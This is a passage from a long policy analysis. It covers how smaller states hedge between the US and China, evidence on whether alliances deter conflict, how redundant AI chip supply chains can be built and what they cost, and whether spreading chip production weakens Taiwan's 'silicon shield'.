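Rivals can also compete for a country that has not chosen a side. They usually offer loans, discounts and technology, which benefits the country and does not threaten peace. The competition becomes dangerous when one power believes it is about to lose a place it considers vital. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Smaller States Survive a World on Fire* therefore distinguishes between hedging to reduce risk and hedging for gain, in which a state seeks benefits by working closely with one power on matters the other finds threatening. The article names Ukraine, Georgia and, at times, the Philippines as states whose local disputes became part of a great-power confrontation they could not control.

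By this distinction, a country that buys antennas from both Huawei and Ericsson is reducing its risk. A country that offered a Chinese military laboratory time on American chips would be hedging for gain, and the United States would probably respond.

### Restricted chips and third countries

US officials already worry about what passes through hedging countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese companies have responded to US controls by importing Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies and by training models in Southeast Asian data centres.

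In a typical smuggling case, a company in a third country orders chips as if for its own use and then sends them on to China. Inspectors can catch this by checking whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. This check does not detect remote training, because the chips stay in place while a Chinese developer rents them over the internet and takes away only the finished model. The US rule of November 2026 against such rentals therefore depends on data-centre operators finding out who their customers really are, which is difficult if the customer is a shell company.

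A hedging country suits both methods because it can buy American chips legally and has close commercial ties with China. Its government does not have to be involved. Leaks have mixed effects on escalation. They give Washington a reason to tighten controls on both the third country and China, which is economic escalation. But they also slow the growth of the American lead in computing power, which eases the commitment problem. Without good figures on how much computing power leaks, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

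### The nearest thing to a direct test

There seems to be no statistical study of whether great powers fight less often when the smaller states around them hedge more. Korolev (2025) compares Georgia, Ukraine, Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, but its aim is to explain why hedging served some of these states and badly harmed others.

Sweijs comes closer to answering this question. He argues that small powers help to keep the peace when alliances are loose and the ranking of the great powers is stable, and that they make war more likely when alliances are tight and the ranking is unstable. His evidence comes from two periods, 1815 to 1914 and 1945 to 1989, which are too few to separate the effect of loose alliances from the effects of other differences between the periods. Governments also tighten their alliances when they expect a war, which would produce the same pattern even if the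 alliances had no effect. If Sweijs is right, hedging offers less reassurance today than it might have in calmer times, because the United States and China are contesting their ranking.

### What the statistics on defence pacts show

Researchers have much more data on defence pacts than on hedging, which is close to the opposite of joining one. A state that hedges by staying out of a pact gives up some protection if pacts prevent attacks, but is safer if pacts provoke them.

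Many of these studies list each pair of countries twice for every year, with each country once as the possible attacker and once as the possible target. The researchers record whether the possible attacker started a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as war. They then compare targets that had allies pledged to defend them with targets that did not, allowing for factors such as distance and military strength.

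In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found fewer disputes where outsiders had pledged to defend the target, and more where they had pledged to help the challenger attack or to stay out. She reasoned that attackers are usually more optimistic about fighting one country than several. For states that hedge, the finding on neutrality suggests that formally promising to stay out can be worse for peace than leaving a challenger in doubt.

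Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the analysis in 2011 to the whole world from 1816 to 2001. Countries with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a Rice University press release. The second finding counts against the fear that protected states become reckless and draw their allies into conflicts.

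In a later study by Leeds and co-authors, a state whose alliance provides for close military coordination in peacetime was 23 per cent less likely to become the target of a dispute than one whose alliance requires little, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). This is a relative reduction, so a risk of 10 per cent would fall to 7.7 per cent. The figure compares states with different kinds of alliance, so it does not measure the benefit of having an alliance rather than none.

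Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, divided the record into ten-year windows, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the amount of conflict before and after. Until 1945, new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars. From then until 2000, they were associated with fewer disputes but no fewer wars, according to *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study. States often seek allies because they already expect trouble. The researchers tried to correct for this, but acknowledged that they had not fully solved the problem and could not draw conclusions about cause.

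In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied that their result holds under many of these changes in method. They argued that the change that alters it may suit a test of whether alliances are a step towards war, but not a test of deterrence. A ten-year window captures only the start of a pact, when tension may be at its highest, although a pact that works should deter attackers in its thirtieth year as well as its first. Comparing countries, however, may make pacts appear to cause peace that their members would have enjoyed anyway.

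Two later studies of this question reached different answers. Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, reanalysed both teams' data and found signs that alliances provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and otherwise deter it. The United States and China have plenty of such history, so this finding suggests that American pacts in Asia are more likely to deter conflict than to provoke it.

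Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, estimated the formation of alliances and the start of disputes together, to allow for causes that are hard to measure and may influence both, such as how hostile a rival's leaders seem. He found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked disputes. Williams (2026), in the teaching text *Alliances and War*, ran a simpler test on the years 1816 to 2014 and also found no significant effect, but thought the measure too crude because it included pacts that would not have applied to the attacker.

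A country that hedges gives up some protection against attack if Leeds and Johnson are right, and none if Campbell is right. Neither result supports the stronger claim that staying out of alliances makes a country safer. The best evidence for that claim comes from the period before 1945.

### States caught between two rivals

The evidence on buffer states, which lie between two rivals, is less comforting for hedgers. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) studied why states cease to exist using event history analysis, which estimates how different factors affect the chance of an event over time. After accounting for power and alliances, she found that buffer states were significantly more likely to disappear than other states. She attributes this to a commitment problem, in which each rival fears that the other will seize the country between them and neither can credibly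 promise to leave it alone. Being strong did not reliably help a state survive.

Fazal also found that conquest and occupation almost stopped eliminating states after 1945, so the historical danger may be a poor guide to a country's chances of survival now. Most of today's technology hedgers are also not buffers in her sense, because they do not lie on an invasion route between the United States and China.

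Her study concerns the survival of small states, which can conflict with peace between large ones. Sweijs uses the partitions of Poland by Russia, Austria and Prussia in 1772, 1793 and 1795 to illustrate how great powers can settle their differences at a smaller country's expense. A country that helps to keep the peace by being available to both sides may still end up worse off.

### From military pacts to technology ties

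These findings apply only partly to chips and cloud services. Unlike a telecom contract, a defence pact adds to the number of countries an attacker expects to fight. The 23 per cent reduction came from joint military preparation, which no equipment supplier provides. Technology can affect the odds in a war, for example if a country's data centres serve one side's forces, but the effect is less direct and slower.

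States without a defence pact also include isolated countries and committed neutrals as well as hedgers, so a result for the whole group may not hold for hedgers. Most of the studies measure attacks on individual countries rather than wars between great powers, which are so rare that researchers can learn little about them from statistics.

Defence cooperation agreements are a closer parallel. These agreements between two countries cover matters such as exercises, joint research and the arms trade, but don't oblige either country to fight for the other. Countries have signed more than 2,000 since 1980. Williams cites research by Brandon Kinne which found that they predict peace between the two signatories. Many hedgers have similar ties with both great powers, but peace between Singapore and each of them does not imply peace between China and the United States.

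Alliances and wars can occur together without one causing the other, and the same is true of excluding Huawei and tension with China. Darren Lim noted in Asia Times that governments that followed Australia in excluding Huawei typically share fewer security interests with China than those that use the company's equipment. A researcher who compared the two groups would probably find more tension with Beijing among those that excluded Huawei, but that would not show that the exclusion caused the tension.

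### How much room hedgers have in 2026

Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, puts the most visible pressure on smaller states to take a side. Digital Policy Alert lists nine governments behind the group's launch in December 2025, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, though the Dutch had still not signed a month later. Kara (2026), in *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’*, reports that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January. Ten more countries signed in June. The European Commission also signed for the EU that month, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

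Membership of Pax Silica seems to require little so far. At a December briefing, a US official mentioned information sharing but gave few other details of what signatories would have to do, and did not directly answer a question about curbing exports to China. One analyst called it "a largely symbolic gesture" in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. The declaration is "not legally binding", according to Agence Europe. But the group's scope has grown. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that joined to secure its mineral supply may now also face expectations about its domestic laws.

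A hedger gives up little by signing a declaration like this and can go on buying from China. Washington has more leverage through the chips themselves, because it can attach conditions to a sale or refuse a licence. Even the EU, which has more to bargain with than smaller buyers, did not take access for granted. Agence Europe reports that the Commission joined on the understanding that an earlier joint statement with Washington guaranteed the EU's supply of advanced chips, and that it would seek confirmation that no export restrictions would apply.

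China is making its own offers. Asia Times reported that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. One columnist, Chen Xia, thought the United States wanted global AI rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. These readings are partisan, but they suggest that people in Beijing also count partners as gains in the contest.

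Both powers read smaller states' purchases as signs of alignment, partly because they now define security more broadly. Lim points out that the first Trump administration claimed "economic security is national security", and that the Chinese Communist Party tends to treat anything that might weaken its legitimacy as a security threat. But each power also has a reason for restraint, since too much pressure could drive a valuable country to the other side. This protects Singapore better than it protects a country that neither power badly needs.

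The war with Iran may have made hedging more attractive. The Korea Economic Institute's *The Path Forward for Alliance Modernization and Redesigning the U.S.-South Korea Alliance* says the war began in February 2026 and argues that it made restructuring that alliance urgent. A distant war can aggravate both of Snyder's fears. Governments that host American forces may worry about being dragged in, and those that rely on American protection in Asia may worry that the ships and missiles have gone elsewhere. An Asia Times photo caption described the members of ASEAN as reassessing their relations with America during the war. Without polling or a policy change that can be traced to the war, the caption is weak evidence that Southeast Asian governments have changed their positions.

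Hedging states mostly describe their position as a necessity. "It is not possible for us to choose one or the other," Singapore's then prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, said of the United States and China, citing his country's extensive ties with both. Mayer and Afterman, in *Do more clubbing*, advise such countries to join many small groups, each built around a particular issue, and to avoid groups directed against either power. Pax Silica is hard to classify by that standard, because its purpose is to reduce dependence on China but its members have not had to give up trade with China.

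Australia shows how hard it can be for a country to act on even a clear preference for one side. It is a US ally with large mineral reserves, and Washington has sought it as a supplier, but it still depends heavily on China to process what it mines, according to the Lowy Institute. Building its own processing industry would take years, and a fall in lithium prices has already put some plans in doubt. Whichever side it is on, Australia will keep an economic tie to China until it has another way to process its minerals.

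## What makes a chip supply chain redundant?

Chipmaking has the same weakness as Australia's minerals industry, but at more stages. An AI chip passes through at least seven stages, in several countries, before it runs in a server. A second factory at one stage adds little redundancy if the next stage has only one.

### From design software to the server

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia describe what a circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it against the rules of the factory that will make it. According to Ford's *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, which dates from the early days of the American chip subsidies, three suppliers based in the United States (Cadence, Synopsys and the Siemens-owned Mentor Graphics) had 85 per cent of the EDA market.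 A cutoff would delay new designs but would not stop production of finished ones. Washington has already used such a cutoff against China, as Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*.

The factory, called a fab, prints the layout onto a thin disc of silicon (a wafer) one layer at a time by projecting light through a patterned mask. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines that supply it. A fab that already owns these machines can keep printing as long as it gets spare parts and service, so a disruption at ASML would hurt new fabs first.

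A shortage of wafers or chemicals would do damage faster, because a fab uses them every day. By Liu's figures, Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, although China is the largest producer of raw silicon. The most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, comes mainly from Japanese companies. In 2021 the consultancy BCG counted more than 50 points across the industry where one region held over 65 per cent of the world market, though it did not consider them all equally risky.

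Fabrication is the best-known chokepoint. In 2021, BCG found that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the capacity for chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 8 per cent. Those figures are out of date, because Intel and TSMC, Taiwan's dominant contract manufacturer, now both make such chips in Arizona. But the supply chain still depends on TSMC, which had about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that the various kinds of AI processor all came to his company and used the same leading-edge processes.

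An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking and connecting ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 95 per cent of global supply, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. But Micron makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States.

Advanced packaging mounts the processor and memory stacks close together on one base so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. Qin and Yang (2026) report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the small city of Taibao is turning from sugarcane fields into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T,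 because customers who can get their chips packaged elsewhere will buy more wafers from TSMC.

The last stage is assembling the packaged chips into servers with circuit boards, power supplies and cooling. Many firms can do this, and the work is easier to move than chip fabrication.

### Forms of redundancy and what they cost

Companies and governments can prepare for a failure in several ways, but most take far longer to start working than a crisis allows.

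| Form of redundancy | Time before it helps | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | None, until it runs out | The buyer, or a government |
| Spare capacity in a working fab | About 12 weeks, the average lead time before the 2021 shortage | The manufacturer |
| Second source, already qualified | About 12 weeks if it has room | The buyer, who designs and tests twice |
| Second source, chosen after the failure | About five years at the leading edge | The buyer and the new manufacturer |
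| Distant site of the same manufacturer | Two to five years to build | The manufacturer, taxpayers and customers |
| Substitute design | Days if the software already runs on it, otherwise months | The buyer |

Stockpiles suit chips that don't change. A carmaker may use the same simple controller for years, while an AI chip loses much of its value when the next generation arrives. Yet carmakers kept few chips in stock before the pandemic to save money. They cut their orders when sales collapsed in spring 2020, and electronics companies took the chips instead. Ford cites an estimate that the car industry lost $210 billion in sales in 2021.

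Qualification is the slow part of adding a second source. The buyer has to adapt its design to another manufacturer's process, make test chips, check that they work reliably, and wait for the manufacturer to prepare capacity. Wei estimates that this takes about five years. He has an interest in making a switch sound hard, but he gave a similar figure, five to seven years, for his own company to develop a new process and bring it into volume production. Ford estimates that a start-up spends roughly $30 million to prove a prototype chip and another $100 million or more to reach volume production. A buyer that wants two manufacturers may have to pay much of that twice.

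A distant site run by the same manufacturer avoids most of the redesign, though customers still have to qualify their chips on the new line. It also costs more to run. An industry estimate in Ford's chapter found that a fab in the United States costs 25 to 50 per cent more over ten years than one in Asia. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the next few years and by three to four points later. Three points of its second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion is about $1.2 billion. TSMC can absorb that with a gross margin of 67.7 per cent, but a less profitable company might not build the second site without a subsidy.

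Substitute designs are often less independent than they look. A developer worried about relying on Nvidia could also make its models run on AMD's chips, but both companies rely on TSMC for fabrication and on the same three firms for memory. Wei made a similar point about the central processors in AI data centres. They come in three competing architectures, but nearly all the companies behind them are TSMC's customers.

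Nobody has seriously tried to duplicate the entire chip supply chain. BCG estimated in 2021 that making each region self-sufficient would require at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. The industry has grown a great deal since, so the cost would presumably be higher today.

### How much risk a second site removes

Suppose each of two sites has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year for its own reasons, such as an earthquake, and there is a 1 per cent chance of something that stops both, such as a flaw in shared software. These figures are illustrative, since no one has reliable real ones. With one site, the chance of losing all supply is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6 per cent. With two, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.2 per cent.

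The shared cause makes up four fifths of the risk that remains. A third site would lower the total only to 1.01 per cent, so after the second site it makes more sense to look for what the sites have in common. Two fabs of the same company share its software and management, and probably many of its chemical suppliers. Fabs of different companies in the same earthquake zone could both be shut down by one earthquake.

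The same method works for a chip that needs both fabrication and packaging. In this example, Taiwan's 5 per cent consists of a 4 per cent chance of an event that stops the whole island's chip industry and a 1 per cent chance of a problem confined to the fab, such as contaminated chemicals. Arizona's 5 per cent and the shared cause's 1 per cent stay the same.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all supply in a year |
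|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging in Taiwan only | 5.9% |
| Fabrication in both places, packaging in Taiwan only | 5.0% |
| Fabrication and packaging in both places | 1.2% |

The Arizona fab alone removes less than one percentage point, because its wafers can't be used in AI servers if an earthquake or a blockade has closed the only packaging plants. It protects against little besides a contaminated fab in Taiwan. Adding packaging in Arizona removes almost four more points. An opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that most wafers made in America will still depend on Taiwan for packaging, materials and know-how. That may be right for the next few years, but the article treats the dependence as close to permanent, and packaging plants are easier to move than it suggests if customers will pay for them.

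Measuring only the risk of losing all supply also overstates the value of small plants, because any surviving output counts as success. Suppose two sites each make half the supply, neither can make more, and a failed site stays closed all year. The average loss is still about 6 per cent of output, the same as with one site, because each chip still depends on a single plant. If each site could expand to three quarters of total demand, the average loss would fall to 3.6 per cent. It would fall to 1.2 per cent only if either site could meet all demand alone, which means paying for twice the capacity that customers normally use.

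### What the new plants produce

TSMC's first fab in Arizona has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. The share of its chips that work is comparable to that in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. The fab will make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and it is now profitable. Its output is still small next to Taiwan's. In the second quarter of 2026, the fab's revenue was more than NT$40 billion, about 3 per cent of TSMC's total (何, 2026, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*). Some of its AI chips still go to Taiwan for packaging.

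TSMC has announced far more plants in Arizona than it has in operation. It plans to spend $265 billion there on 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). One of the 12 is producing. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but TSMC explained that it had not increased. The company gave no production date for the new fab.

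The second fab shows how long a finished building can take to start producing chips. The building was finished in 2025. TSMC is now installing equipment and has brought forward volume production of 3-nanometre chips to the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese account of its October results call. Before then, engineers must get the line to produce working chips consistently, and customers must qualify their designs on it. Equipment will go into the third fab from September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and TSMC aims for volume production there by the end of the decade.

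TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years to reach production, compared with about two for a typical fab in Taiwan. The five years seem to run from TSMC's announcement in 2020 rather than the start of construction, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Later fabs should go faster, because TSMC has trained people and found local suppliers. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that two such plants should start operating by 2028. Until then, the United States is roughly in the position described in the middle row of the table above for TSMC's AI chips.

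TSMC is also expanding at home. In October it reported nearly 25 projects under way worldwide and plans for 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six overseas. Arizona's output can therefore grow quickly without Taiwan's share falling much.

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and its fab in Dresden, Germany, could keep a car factory running, but neither can replace a fab that makes AI processors. The Kumamoto fab was in volume production by October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, and TSMC is adding capacity there for image sensors. The Dresden fab, still under construction at that time, is for chips used in cars and industrial equipment. TSMC also plans a 3-nanometre fab in Japan, which could replace one that makes AI processors. In 2025 Wei said that the timing of the second Japanese plant and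 of Dresden would depend on customers and market conditions, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

More TSMC sites do not give buyers a second supplier. Intel is the closest to one in the United States, and it began mass production with its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025, but customers who have designed chips for TSMC would have to redesign them before Intel could make them. Samsung, which makes processors for other companies as well as memory, announced a $17 billion fab in Texas and first expected to open it in 2024, but had not begun production there by mid-2025. Japan's state-backed Rapidus made its first 2-nanometre test transistors that year and plans volume production in 2027. Elon Musk's planned Terafab would be another newcomer, but TSMC has discussed using capacity there on condition that TSMC runs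 the factory, which would add a site but not an independent supplier.

Governments are helping to pay for redundant chip supply. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing. Micron won more than $6 billion for two fabs in Idaho and one in New York, none of which will open before 2027. The US programme aims to raise the share of Micron's memory made in the US from under 2 per cent to 10 per cent over the next decade. The European Union set a goal of 20 per cent of the world chip market by 2030, but in 2025 its Court of Auditors called that very unlikely, citing a European Commission forecast of 11.7 per cent. Germany is contributing about €5 billion to the Dresden fab, which will do more to secure chips for Europe's car industry than for AI.

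China has the hardest task, because American and allied export controls force it to replace many stages at once. It has had the most success in memory. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM and supplies Huawei, and another Chinese firm, YMTC, is gaining market share in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In AI processors, Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's, and that comparison is a better measure of China's progress than any list of new fabs. China cannot buy EUV machines, so its chipmakers have to print fine layers in several passes with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. But a Chinese substitute that performs worse is still useful as insurance, because it is meant to keep some supply going if Washington cuts off the rest.

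### Why memory makers had nothing in reserve

The memory shortage of 2026 showed that chips can run short without a war or an embargo, even with three large suppliers in two countries. When demand from AI companies surged, all three were at full capacity and gave priority to high-bandwidth memory because it earned them more. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will take between 50 and 70 per cent of all memory chips produced this year. Makers of phones, laptops and cars have had to compete for the rest. Carmakers cannot quickly switch suppliers because qualifying a new part takes a long time.

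SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), while Intel's chief executive has suggested 2028. Supply is slow to respond because a new plant takes at least two years to build and equip (CIGI, *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*) and manufacturing processes have become more complex. Samsung and SK Hynix both expect supply to grow slowly despite their higher spending (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

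A memory maker could have built a spare fab in advance for $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. If the company spreads $20 billion over ten years, the idle fab costs $2 billion a year before wages and electricity. If the chance of needing it in any year is 5 per cent, the fab would have to earn $40 billion in a year when it is needed to break even. That is conceivable, since SK Hynix made an operating profit of about $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the company earned that profit, about 80 per cent of its revenue, because memory was scarce. Extra output would have lowered the price of everything else it sold. Its customers would have received most of the benefit of the spare fab, and they had not offered to pay for it.

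Memory makers also remember oversupply. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that another glut could arrive by 2028 if AI spending slows just as the new fabs open. Investors are already nervous. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, the same week the company announced record profits. TSMC is careful for the same reason. Wei said that he believes what each customer tells him about future demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", and his staff check the progress of customers' data centres to make sure the chips won't end up in storage.

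Large buyers have protected themselves with contracts. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in advance. Such contracts give cloud companies a more secure supply and give SK Hynix some confidence to build. It plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity this year, up from about $23 billion in 2025. Until new capacity is ready, though, contracts only determine which buyers go short. Stockpiling that starts too late has a similar effect. CIGI describes hoarding by manufacturers and street traders during the present shortage, and Ford thinks that Chinese firms' stockpiling before expected US sanctions made the 2021 shortage worse. A government that wants a reserve has to build it while chips are plentiful, when the expense is hardest to justify.

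China's CXMT is a fourth memory supplier, alongside Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Apple has argued for letting companies buy Chinese memory for ordinary consumer electronics, and CXMT could provide some of it. But the Pentagon lists both CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, as companies linked to China's military, and YMTC is also on a US trade blacklist. One proposal would allow the Chinese chips only in products sold in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose opening the market to Chinese makers, which would also bring them new competition. For an American phone company, buying Chinese memory would be the quickest way to add a supplier in 2026, but it would increase the dependence on China that US policy is trying to reduce.

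## Does spreading chip production make a war over Taiwan less likely?

If a war closed Taiwan's chip plants, the new plants in Arizona would still supply some chips. That would reduce American buyers' losses, but it does not make a war less likely. Taiwan's dominance of leading-edge production may help deter an attack, and if so, each plant that opens elsewhere weakens the deterrent a little.

### The silicon shield and its critics

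The silicon shield, a phrase from a book by the journalist Craig Addison, is the claim that Taiwan's role in chipmaking deters an attack on it. ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* divides the claim into two parts. China would hesitate to invade because a war would cut off chips it depends on, and the United States would be more likely to fight for the island because it depends on them too. The first part may already be weakening, as China's share of Taiwan's chip exports fell from 61.2 per cent in 2020 to 53.8 per cent in 2023.

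Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued in 2022 that Taiwan's chip industry is a poor deterrent because a war would cost China far more than the loss of the chips. It cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war with the United States would cut China's GDP by 25 to 35 per cent, and a BCG estimate that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cost the world's device makers $490 billion in revenue. China's GDP was then about $18 trillion, so a 25 per cent fall would be $4.5 trillion. Even if China bore the entire $490 billion loss, that would be about 11 per cent of the fall in GDP. Lost revenue understates the harm, since shortages spread to other industries, but a government prepared to lose trillions is unlikely to be deterred by losing the chips. A government that did care about the chips could delay an attack until it made its own.

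The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, accepts that the chips raise the economic cost of using force but thinks Beijing puts unification first. CFR expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. But in less extreme circumstances, when Taiwan has made no such declaration and Beijing can wait, the added economic cost could still deter an attack.

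Defense Priorities also doubts the second part of the shield. It argues that even if the United States badly needs Taiwan's chips, it makes little sense to protect them with a war that would do far more harm than losing them. CFR is less sceptical because it expects the United States to rely on Taiwan for decades and so keep a large stake in peace.

Taiwan's fabs would soon be of little use to China if it captured them, though some people worry that they attract an attack. In June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that China should seize TSMC if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that TSMC could not run without its foreign suppliers of machines, software and chemicals, and that ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. It concludes that China is deterred by the whole network of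 suppliers, of which TSMC is only one part. On this view, a TSMC fab in Arizona does little to weaken deterrence, because China still depends on the same network. The paper objects to moving the entire chain inside the United States.

Taiwanese opinion is divided. Some people fear that plants abroad will hollow out the chip industry that protects the island, its "silicon shield". The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0*, written from a Taiwanese perspective in 2024, argues that the plants in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden extend Taiwan's influence and tie other democracies more closely to it. It also argues that even if Beijing cares more about politics than chips, other governments would have to act if it attacked, because the world economy would be in danger. Foreign plants create this tie only while they need Taiwan's engineers and research. This may be why senior Taiwanese science officials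 want to keep the most advanced research at home, as Roger Chifeng Liu reports in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*. Liu regards the shield as a changeable mix of leverage and vulnerability rather than dependable protection.

Belief in the shield may carry its own risk. Defense Priorities suspects it has helped keep Taiwan's defence spending low. ISDP wants Taiwan to make up for a weaker shield with stronger defences, and notes that the government has announced plans to spend more than 3 per cent of GDP on its military.

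### An attacker's calculation

A simple model shows why the effect of new plants is hard to predict. Suppose that conquering Taiwan is worth 100 points to the attacker. If outsiders stay out, an invasion has a 90 per cent chance of success and brings military losses of 20 points, so it is worth 70. If they intervene, the chance of success falls to 40 per cent and the losses rise to 50, so it is worth −10. In either case, the attacker also loses peacetime trade, including chips, worth t points. If q is the chance of intervention, an attack is worth 70 − 80q − t. The attacker goes ahead if this is greater than zero, the value assigned to peace.

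| Situation | Chance of intervention (q) | Lost trade (t) | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 35 | −5 |
| China makes more of its own chips | 50% | 20 | +10 |
| Outsiders have other suppliers and less reason to fight | 30% | 35 | +11 |
| Both of the above | 30% | 20 | +26 |
| Outsiders have other suppliers and can better afford to fight | 60% | 35 | −13 |
| Outsiders are less likely to fight but keep up sanctions for longer | 40% | 45 | −7 |

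The numbers are invented, but some of the results do not depend on them. Redundant chip production in China always reduces China's losses from an attack. Redundant production elsewhere reduces outsiders' losses, which can lead them to care less about Taiwan or to support it more firmly. In this example, if the chance of intervention falls by ten percentage points, the value of an attack to China rises by eight points. Outsiders can offset that if their new plants let them maintain sanctions that increase China's losses by at least eight points.

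Pham and Scholten worry about the fourth row, in which both powers retreat into self-sufficiency, and argue that American export controls push China in that direction. In the model, controls can weaken the shield even before China builds anything, because t includes only trade that China would have kept in peacetime. If controls already block most of China's chip purchases and t falls from 35 to 10, an attack is worth +20 to China.

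New plants abroad can also remove a reason to attack. The Diplomat's article argues that a halt in Taiwan would probably hurt the United States and its allies more than China. A government that feared falling permanently behind in AI might welcome such a halt, because closing TSMC's fabs would slow the American build-up of computing power. If the damage to its rival were worth ten points to Beijing, an attack at the starting point would be worth +5 instead of −5. A full second source outside Taiwan would remove those ten points, though the present Arizona plants are far too small to do so.

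The model leaves out the possibility that a collision at sea starts a war neither side planned. In such a war, chips would mainly affect how quickly the two sides stopped fighting.

### RAND's exercise with American officials and companies

The second part of the shield depends on what outsiders would do once their chip supply was at risk. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on this question run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Players discussed how they would respond to an imagined crisis. The members of the three teams came from the executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips, and RAND staff decided what China, Taiwan and the rest of the world did.

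Both scenarios begin with China demanding unification in 2025. Chinese forces begin what Beijing calls a quarantine, inspecting all air and sea cargo, and forbid Taiwan to sell high-end chips to the United States. In the first scenario, Taiwan gives in after a year of debate. China takes over the fabs intact, and its share of the world's high-end logic chips (processors, here those below 22 nanometres) rises from 2 to 43 per cent. Skilled Taiwanese workers begin to leave, and the teams have to decide how to respond.

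In the second scenario, Taiwan refuses, but it asks the United States not to intervene and tries to placate Beijing by stopping high-end exports to everyone. The teams then make their first decision. Next, China cuts off the island's fuel imports, the fabs close, and the teams decide again. By then the world has lost 41 per cent of its capacity for high-end logic chips and 35 per cent for simpler ones.

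In the first scenario, the government teams wanted to act quickly, for example to stop American designs from reaching the captured fabs. The companies wanted to keep buying, and saw hasty action by Washington as the greater threat to their business. In the second scenario the teams moved closer together, and the companies accepted that the government would have to ration chips. Most players had not known how much depended on Taiwan, and they often asked first for more analysis. Some proposed stockpiling or recycling chips, which RAND judged unrealistic because manufacturers make high-end chips for particular products.

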